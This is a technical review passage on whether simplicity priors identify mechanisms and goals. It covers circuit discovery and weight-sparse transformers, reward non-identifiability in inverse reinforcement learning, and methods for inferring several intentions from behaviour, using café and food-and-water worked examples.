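Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. To test whether this was because the models process rare and common words differently, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy almost as much in the other conditions as in that one, as the last column shows. Specialised edges should have helped mainly in the condition where they were found.

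In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, because in the largest model the edges that met this requirement recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. This is consistent with ACDC choosing among redundant paths, which would leave few edges that appear every time.

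The tests can detect some real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. They checked by ablation that the two rules used different components in six of these models. In those six, circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

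*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is a partial reply to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It confirms that rival circuits are common in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but also shows that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. The edges common to all conditions also suggest a shared mechanism, since they include most of the attention heads known to be involved in copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous word, and others find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next.

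However, {A} and {B} would pass the same tests, because each gives the right output on every input and so would work on the other's examples. In the tests with two rules, the rules gave different answers, so those tests show that the method can distinguish mechanisms that compute different things, but not that it can distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same thing.

Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish whether the models contain several independent paths. They suggest testing this by ablating several circuits. In the two-path network, for example, the output is preserved if either A or B is ablated, but not if both are. Their results also provide little evidence about Méloux and colleagues' rival interpretations, in which the same neurons could implement different algorithms.

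### Training networks with few connections

Most networks aren't trained to use few connections, so a preference for small circuits may be wrong about them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

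They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they fixed every node outside it at its average activation. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary, dense model. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. Any non-zero weight between two nodes counts as an edge, and in a dense model nearly every weight is non-zero.

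The circuits themselves are more persuasive. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than the circuit's small size.

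Sparse training therefore makes the parsimony prior more accurate for these models. Sober asked for independent evidence that hidden causes are few, and the training procedure provides it for connections. But a model with few connections can still have several paths for one behaviour. In the bracket circuit, the opening bracket activates three separate channels that all serve as detectors. Gao and colleagues sometimes combined redundant nodes by hand, and warn that this can hide real differences. The two-path problem could therefore arise in a sparse model too, although a tight limit on the number of weights leaves less room for spare paths.

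For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes its predictions considerably worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its interpretability. The larger model is no more complex if complexity is measured by the number of non-zero weights, but it is more complex if measured in bits, because the location of each non-zero weight takes more bits to specify. Making the model ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits per non-zero weight.

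Gao and colleagues have not scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in small sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

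To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. They train the sparse model so that its computation can replace part of the dense model's with as little change in the output as possible. Their results are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it may merge or split the dense model's features as other sparse autoencoders do. If it does, even a complete and correct circuit in the sparse model might differ from the dense model's mechanism.

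## Why a simplicity prior does not identify an agent's reward

Researchers who study circuits can read and ablate every part of a network, but those who infer an agent's goals often have only a record of what it did. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced in 2000, is the problem of finding a reward function that explains such a record.

In each state, the agent takes an action that leads to each possible next state with some probability. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and its reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking a in s. The agent aims for a high total reward over time, but multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

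Parsimony was part of the motivation for inverse reinforcement learning from the start. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) quotes Ng and Russell calling reward a "more parsimonious description of behavior". For example, a chess player's policy has to specify a move for every position, while the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

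Methods for inferring rewards also use simplicity assumptions. Every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell looked for rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives, with an optional L1 penalty that favours small rewards. Many later methods build the reward from a short list of features, such as the distance and hilliness of a route. Most also assume one fixed reward for the whole record of behaviour, which fails if the agent switches between goals.

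### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Real agents don't always choose the best action, so maximum-entropy methods assume that better actions are only more likely. If Q(s, a) is the long-run value of an action, the policy is

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that economists arrived at the same model independently, by assuming that people respond to influences that the observer can't see.

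Even if we know the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the exact policy, many rewards fit. Two rewards r and r̃ produce the same policy if and only if

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ of the state, called a potential. Moving to s′ costs γΦ(s′) now and pays back Φ(s′) one step later, which is worth γΦ(s′) now. The two amounts cancel. The remaining term, Φ(s), is the same for every action available in s, so it can't affect the choice.

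Suppose a person begins each hour at home or in a café and can either stay or walk to the other place. The true reward is 1 for each hour that begins in the café, and γ is 0.9. At home, the person walks to the café 71 per cent of the time, and in the café, they stay 71 per cent of the time. All the rewards below produce exactly this behaviour:

| Reward | Home, stay | Home, walk | Café, stay | Café, walk | Sum of absolute values | Chance of setting out if the road is closed |
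|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes being in the café (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Dislikes being at home | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Likes the walk there, dislikes the walk back | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 18 | 99.99% |
| Likes staying in the café, dislikes staying at home | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 3.16 | 71% |

Simplicity doesn't identify the true reward. A suitable potential can make any two of the four entries zero, so six rewards, including the first four in the table, tie for the fewest non-zero entries. An L1 penalty would select the fourth, which has the smallest total absolute value of all the rewards that fit. The last row is an example of what Rawat and Rust call the "trivial estimator", which fits any policy of this kind because it just restates the policy as a reward.

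The differences between the rewards matter when the environment changes. In the last column, a closed road sends anyone who leaves home straight back. A person who only likes being in the café has no reason to set out rather than stay in, but a robot trained on the third reward would set out almost every hour. Other predictions are the same under all five rewards. If the café started paying people 1 an hour to be there, each reward would imply that the person sets out 86 per cent of the time, because adding the same payment to each leaves the potential between them unchanged.

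Economists usually remove the ambiguity by choosing one action in each state, the anchor, and assuming its reward. Kang calls this a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The example supports Rawat and Rust. Only the fourth reward fits if both walks have a reward of zero, and only the third fits if staying has a reward of zero in both places. The two anchors fit the existing data equally well but lead to very different predictions for the closed road.

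Assuming that the reward depends only on the state works better here, because it leaves only the first two rewards in the table and others that differ from them by a constant. Watching the person while the road is closed would give the same answer without that assumption. More generally, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions is enough to identify its reward up to a constant. But their proof assumes that we know how the agent plans.

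### Inferring the planner as well

People make systematic mistakes, so a researcher who wants to know what they value also has to infer their planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a planner p as a function that takes any reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

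Without further assumptions, any reward R is compatible with any policy π, because the agent's planner could be one that returns π whatever the reward. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, since this planner can return whatever the agent does there too.

The obvious response is to prefer simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, which is an idealised form of description length. They show that three "degenerate" pairs are close to the simplest possible:

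- The indifferent planner always follows π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Any compatible pair can generate π, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. A program for π is therefore barely longer than a program for the simplest pair. Turning π into a degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions. If K is complexity and c is a small constant, then for every compatible pair (p, R),

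K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Suppose the person in the example now always stays put, whether at home or in the café. A friend might say that they like the café but always put off the walk. This explanation combines the café reward with a planner that stays at home whenever it is there and otherwise plans well. Staying at home forever is worth 0, while walking to the café and staying there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the friend thinks the person is losing 9 units. The table compares this explanation with four others:

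| Planner | Home, stay | Home, walk | Café, stay | Café, walk | What a helper maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts off leaving home | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Take the person to the café |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Leave the person where they are |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Make the person walk back and forth every hour |
| Reversed procrastinator | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Keep the person at home |

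The last row is the friend's explanation with both parts reversed. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats a reward R the way p would treat −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. Here the reversed pair describes someone who dislikes the café but can't bring themselves to leave, so their mistake is staying there rather than, as the friend thinks, staying at home. This explanation also has a complexity of 9 units.

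The reversed pair is the more serious problem. A researcher could exclude the three degenerate pairs by name, but every sensible explanation has a reversed version that is about as complex and leads to the opposite recommendation.

### How strong is the argument?

The results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the friend's explanation, making it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can express operations such as negation and choosing the largest value. The restriction is fair, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

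Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other may still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. A language in which "choose the highest reward" is shorter to write than "choose the lowest" could therefore strongly favour the friend's explanation over its reverse. But that preference would come from the choice of language, which would amount to assuming that people usually pursue what they value.

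Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, and penalising only the planner's favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others. If running time counts as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still close to the simplest, because its planner runs π whatever the reward is.

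The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give three arguments for it. First, a full account of human bias would have to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Third, nobody has found a simple way to derive people's values from their behaviour, despite a long search.

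These arguments show that the acceptable explanation is complex, but a human policy is complex too. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour stores what they want and simulates how they plan. The acceptable pair would then be about as simple as any other, and the degenerate pairs would be the same program with a few extra instructions. None of the three arguments rules this out. However, it is far from certain that brains store values separately from planning, and even if they do, the reversed pair would be almost as simple as the acceptable one.

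The same problem arises in physics, where one could explain the whole history of the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. But physicists can start the same kind of system in different conditions and see which regularities persist. The equivalent experiment on a person would be to change what they value while leaving their planning alone.

### Evidence and assumptions that could help

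Researchers can sometimes come close to that experiment. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, whose reward is reasonably clear because they want to win. Knowing the reward let the researchers infer the players' beliefs about where to serve. Similarly, one could learn how people plan in tasks with known rewards and then use that planner to infer what they want elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and reward in separate steps in 2019 but found significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The approach also assumes that people plan the same way when the stakes and the subject change.

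Asking the person what they want does not solve the problem by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, and saying "I should go to the café more often" is one of those actions. The indifferent planner explains it as easily as staying at home. To count the statement as evidence of a preference, the observer has to assume that people usually say what they want.

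Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative". These assumptions encode beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't justify them. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that they share many such assumptions.

Evidence about how an agent makes decisions could help distinguish rewards that its behaviour alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read her algorithm, we could check whether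 she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

For an AI, the algorithm is available in principle, but researchers can't interpret it without knowing what its internal variables represent. The variables in Armstrong and Mindermann's two versions of Alice have descriptive names, but researchers have to infer what a neural network's features represent. If a sparse autoencoder merged "strong cards" and "confident opponent" into one feature, the evidence would no longer distinguish Alice's two possible goals.

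An observer could also narrow the choice by limiting irrationality, assuming that the person never loses more than t units compared with the best policy. With t = 5, this would rule out the reversed procrastinator, but also the friend's explanation, since each involves a loss of 9 in one of the two places. The zero reward and the greedy reward would remain, because under them the person makes no mistakes. Assuming that people are nearly rational therefore favours explanations in which they want whatever they do.

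### How far a wrong planner distorts the reward

Most methods choose a planner in advance, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong choice does. Some mistakes are harmless. For example, if the person is less random than the observer assumes, the inferred reward is too large but has the right proportions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact scaling factor, although its result excludes agents that never choose at random.

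Other mistakes can be serious even when very small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards.

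In the café example, an observer could add a reward of −91 for walking to the café, 9 for each hour spent there and 100 for walking home. At a discount factor of 0.91, these additions cancel exactly, so an observer who assumes 0.91 can add them to any reward function without changing the predicted behaviour. If the true factor is 0.9, they no longer cancel, and adding them to the café reward makes staying at home the better choice, even though the observer thinks both versions describe someone who likes the café.

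The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that typical errors are this large. The misleading reward function in the example assigns rewards of 91 and 101, while the true one assigns nothing larger than 1, so an L1 penalty would easily reject the misleading one. A parsimony prior can therefore be useful here, even though it failed to find the true reward function earlier. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true one.

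They also prove that very different rewards can lead to almost the same policy. For example, the person sets out 50.2 per cent of the time if the reward for being in the café is 0.01, and 49.8 per cent of the time if it is −0.01. The distance between these rewards is 1, the maximum, because the measure ignores their size. Mistaking one for the other is therefore less serious than the distance suggests, since someone who barely likes the café loses little by staying at home.

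Skalse and Abate cite more moderate experimental results. In a 2021 study, Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias and found that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate.

The planner can also be wrong about what the agent knows or notices. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention on roads with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. If a driver fails to notice the ice and drives over it, an observer who assumes unlimited attention may still find a reward that fits, for instance by adding a bonus for driving over ice.

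Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study records that omit something the agent could see. A doctor's treatment, for example, may look like a mistake only because the record omits the symptom that prompted it. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal, which applies a parsimony prior to missing information instead of rewards. The result can give an observer reason to distrust the inferred reward, but the smallest change need not reproduce what the doctor saw.

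### Keeping every compatible reward

Instead of choosing one reward, a researcher can keep all those that fit the evidence, known as the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the action x that solves

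min over x of [max over r in the feasible set of loss(r, x)].

This minimizes the worst possible loss, and the size of that loss shows how inadequate the evidence is for the task. For the closed road, a researcher could report that the chance of setting out lies between the lowest and highest predictions of the compatible rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies a similar approach to an agent's model of the world and derives bounds on what an AI might do in new situations.

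The approach becomes less useful as the set grows. Suppose the set contains just the procrastinator's reward and its reverse, and the person is at home. Taking them to the café loses nothing under the first reward and 9 under the reverse, while keeping them at home loses 9 under the first and nothing under the reverse. A helper can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an expected loss of 4.5 under either reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is that if any reward is possible, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

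If the task is to report a single reward, the safest answer may not be in the set. For example, the midpoint between liking the café and disliking it is a reward of zero, which neither explanation supports.

More evidence shrinks the set, because a reward must be compatible with all of it. Lazzati and Metelli's framework can combine demonstrations with comparisons, such as the person's statement that they prefer an hour in the café to an hour at home. If the person means what they say, one such comparison would rule out the reversed procrastinator, and the helper would know what to do.

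## Inferring several goals from one record of behaviour

The person in the café example had one reward function, even when nobody could tell which. Many agents switch between several reward functions, which researchers call intentions. An observer who allows for several intentions avoids merging them into one, but then has to decide when to stop adding them.

### Ten runs of ten

Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between food and water, choosing food ten times, then water ten times, and so on. If we fit one fixed reward to this record, the agent will appear indifferent between them, because it chose each 50 times. The fitted model gives every choice a probability of one half, so encoding the record takes 100 bits.

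Now suppose the agent has two intentions, one that always chooses food and one that always chooses water. It switched 9 times out of a possible 99, so the best estimate of its chance of switching is 1 in 11. The first choice takes 1 bit, each switch takes log₂ 11 = 3.459 bits, and each repeat takes log₂ (11/10) = 0.1375 bits:

1 + 9 × 3.459 + 90 × 0.1375 = 44.5 bits.

For a record of this length, the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) adds about 3.3 bits per parameter. The fixed-reward model has one parameter, the preference for food over water, which brings its total to 103 bits. The two-intention model has three (a preference for each intention and the chance of switching), for a total of about 54 bits. Its total is lower only because of the order of the choices, so shuffling them would remove the advantage.

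However, a single reward explains the record just as well if it includes a penalty for switching. Suppose food and water are equally rewarding, but the agent loses 2.3 units of reward whenever it changes from one to the other. Under the maximum-entropy model, it will switch with probability 1/(1 + e^2.3), or about 1 in 11. This model gives every possible sequence of choices the same probability as the two-intention model does, so a longer record would not distinguish them. The single-reward model also has one fewer parameter, so its BIC is slightly better even if the agent really has two goals. An even shorter description, "ten of each, alternating", takes only a few bits and includes no goals.

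Mistakes could help to distinguish the models. A thirsty agent that chose food by accident would probably go straight back to water, while an agent with a cost of switching would tend to stay with food. But this record contains no mistakes, so the observer has to intervene. In the table, the single reward treats food and water as two ways of meeting one need, and the cost is for moving from one side to the other:

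| Intervention | Two intentions | One need and a cost of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent drink its fill | It loses interest in water but not in food | It loses interest in both equally |
| Swap the food and water during a run of food | It follows the food to the other side | It stays on the same side and gets water |

After seeing the agent lose interest only in water, an observer could still write one reward function with separate terms for hunger and thirst. But that function would contain two needs, and the intervention was meant to test whether the agent had two.

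Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a choice between a spout of liquid food and a spout of water. The mice stayed with one spout for long runs, then switched suddenly. When the two needs were about equal, they repeated their previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. A few mice that lacked only food mostly chose food, and a few that lacked only water mostly chose water, which is hard to explain with a single need. Stimulating thirst neurons made hungry mice more likely to choose water, and they kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

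This is good evidence for two needs, but weaker evidence about why the runs last so long. Richman and colleagues could predict a mouse's next choice from its brain activity before the cue to choose, as expected if the mouse had a lasting goal. But a tendency to repeat the last choice would also leave some trace in the brain.

### How multi-intention methods work

To fit a reward to each intention, an observer needs to know when each was active, and to work out when each was active, the observer needs the rewards. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, alternate between the two problems:

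1. Choose the number of intentions, K. Start with K different guesses at the reward and a guess at the chances of switching.
2. Work out the policy that each reward implies, and so how probable each recorded action is under each intention.
3. Combine these with the chances of switching to estimate how likely each intention is at each moment, using the record before and after it.
4. Refit each reward, weighting each moment by the probability that its intention was active.
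5. Re-estimate the chances of switching, and repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

Suppose the current estimates are that a hungry agent chooses food 90 per cent of the time, a thirsty one chooses water 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of switching goals between choices is 1 in 11. If the agent was certainly hungry and now chooses water, the odds that it is still hungry are (10/11 × 0.1) to (1/11 × 0.9), or 10 to 9. After a second water choice, they drop to about 1 to 8. The method therefore treats one unexpected choice as a possible mistake and two in a row as a probable change of goal.

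The starting guesses must differ. If they are all the same, every intention gets the same weights in step 3 and the same reward in step 4, so the intentions stay identical.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let goals mix instead. They model the reward for being in state s at time t as

r_t(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s),

where each uₖ is a fixed map of rewards and its weight αₖ,ₜ drifts gradually. An agent can then want food and water at once, in changing proportions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) similarly recovers rewards whose weights vary over time.

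### Choosing the number of intentions

Researchers set the number of intentions in at least four ways, and each can go wrong in both directions:

| Method | How it can merge goals | How it can split a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the number in advance | The number is too low | The number is too high |
| Penalise extra parameters | A real goal is active too rarely to justify its parameters | An extra intention makes up for something else the model lacks, such as memory |
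| Maximise the likelihood of held-out data | Two goals lead to nearly the same actions | One goal leads to several recurring patterns of behaviour |
| Let a Bayesian prior add intentions as needed | The prior makes new intentions very unlikely | The model creates near-copies and switches between them |

Several research teams have applied these methods to data from the same mice. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, two groups of ten mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. One group was thirsty and had a water port. Zhu and colleagues used BIC, which favoured two intentions for the thirsty mice. They called these intentions "thirsty", which led the mice to the port, and "tired", which led them back to the entrance.

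BIC's penalty can be large in a maze this size. A reward map with one number per location has 127 parameters. With about 4,000 decisions, BIC subtracts about 4.1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter, so another intention has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 500. A goal that was active for only 100 decisions could not do this, because with four possible actions, even going from random guessing to certainty on all 100 would add only 139.

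Ashwood and colleagues used held-out likelihood, fitting the model to 80 per cent of the trips and testing it on the rest. For the thirsty mice, the score levelled off at two maps, "water" and "home", and a third map repeated "water". Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, tried two to five intentions on the same mice and found that three fitted best: water, home and explore. They used stretches of 500 steps, while the other two groups had selected short, similar trips to and from the port. The longer stretches probably included more exploration. The number of intentions inferred therefore depends partly on which behaviour the researchers included.

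How often the model infers a switch of intention also depends on whether the reward includes memory. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a good reason to leave. A reward that depends only on the mouse's current location can't represent this, so the model has to explain the departure as a switch of intention. When Ke and colleagues let the reward depend on the previous location as well, many of the rapid switches disappeared.

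*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number of intentions with a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. Each new trajectory joins an existing intention with probability proportional to the number of trajectories already there, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1, the expected number of intentions under the prior is about five for 100 trajectories and between seven and eight for 1,000. If α is 0.1, it is between one and two for 100. The data can override the prior, but the researcher still has to choose α. Zhu and colleagues warn that related models often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly among them, although a later version discourages this by making intentions persist.

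### PRISM

The chance of switching may depend on events long past, as when an agent gives up after repeated failures. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM), replace the fixed chances of switching with a small recurrent neural network, which reads the record one step at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step it gives each intention k a weight fₖ. If πₖ(a|s) is the probability of the recorded action under intention k, the probability that this intention was active is

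fₖ πₖ(a|s) / Σⱼ fⱼ πⱼ(a|s).

PRISM then refits the rewards with these probabilities as weights, as in step 4 above.

Sheng and colleagues first tested it on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid. The agent either headed for a goal or gave up and returned to the start. Each time it hit a barrier, a hidden frustration counter rose by one, which raised its chance of switching by 15 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. The table shows how far the value of the learned behaviour was from the value of the agent's own behaviour, averaged over five splits of 1,024 trajectories (lower is better):

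| Method | Intentions | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| PRISM's reward-fitting step alone | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 6.61 | 6.76 |

PRISM did best on "abandon". The paper reports that PRISM did best on both intentions, but its results show a lower error on "goal" for a single reward. In this case, merging the two intentions described one well and the other poorly.

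On the labyrinth data, PRISM with three intentions had an average held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' method, and PRISM recovered the same three intentions. Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of robot arms that people controlled remotely. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling.

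Held-out likelihood did not determine the number of intentions in either case, because it improved with every intention they added:

| Intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse labyrinth | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arms | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

They chose three intentions for the mice partly because the task had two obvious destinations, water and home, and exploration was the third intention. They chose four for the robots because five or more made the segments too short to interpret.

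The scores may be misleading. The network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the test scores use the resulting weights, as the equations suggest, the model is given the action it is supposed to predict. In the food and water example, such a network could put all its weight on hunger whenever the agent chose food and on thirst whenever it chose water. It would get a perfect score even if the agent had tossed a coin each time. Each extra intention would let the network signal one more action. This may partly explain why the scores begin to flatten at about four intentions in the labyrinth, which has four actions, but not in the robot data, which has 32.

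### Grouping behaviour before fitting rewards

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find groups of similar trajectories before considering rewards at all. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that two slightly altered versions of one trajectory get similar lists and different trajectories get different ones.
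2. Link each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The number of groups comes out of this step.
3. Fit a separate reward to each group.

The method groups whole trajectories, so it would put the entire food and water record in one group unless someone first split the record into runs.

Mone and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots with three or six known modes of behaviour each, and 100 demonstrations per mode. The main baseline, Ess-InfoGAIL, learns the groups and the rewards together. It needs to know the number of groups in advance and requires labels for a few demonstrations. The scores below measure agreement with the true modes, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match:

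| Robot | True modes | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, 6 groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 groups | Behaviour-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

For every robot, Ess-InfoGAIL did better with the true number of groups than with too few or too many. Pusher and Hopper were easy cases, since grouping the raw trajectories without the neural network in step 1 also gave a perfect score. The method's advantage is clearest on the other three robots.

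On Reacher, an arm that moves its fingertip to one of six targets, the method found 12 groups because it separated the movements to each target by which way the elbow bent. Mone and colleagues count this as a success because the method discovered a real difference that was not in the labels. It is a success as a description of behaviour, but not as a count of goals. The true reward depends on the fingertip's distance from the target and not on the elbow, so the 12 groups split each goal in two.

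The split made the inferred rewards less accurate. The separate rewards had an average distance of 0.71 from the true reward, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. When Mone and colleagues combined the two rewards for each target by taking the higher value, the distance fell to 0.54. But combining them requires someone to decide that the agent cares about the target and not about its elbow.

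### Are the intentions really goals?

The four robot "intentions" that PRISM found look like steps towards a single goal. A person who wants a pot on the other side of the table has to reach for it, grasp it and carry it. A single reward for having the pot there would produce all three actions, as long as the state records where the pot is and whether the gripper is holding it. The names fit the segments well, but they describe the arm's movements rather than the person's goal.

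Zhu and colleagues' second experiment has the same problem. Thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed from time to time. BIC supported two or three intentions, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. Mice chose correctly 86 per cent of the time in "exploitation", 64 per cent in "disengaged" and 56 per cent in "exploration". But the mice presumably wanted water throughout, and their beliefs about where it was or how much attention they were paying may have changed instead. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* describes mice in a similar task with internal states that guide their choices, without giving each state its own goal. Behaviour may not even be enough to tell how the mice learn. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental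 learning* reports that a model that infers hidden changes and a model that learns from rewards both adapt to a switch about as quickly as mice do.

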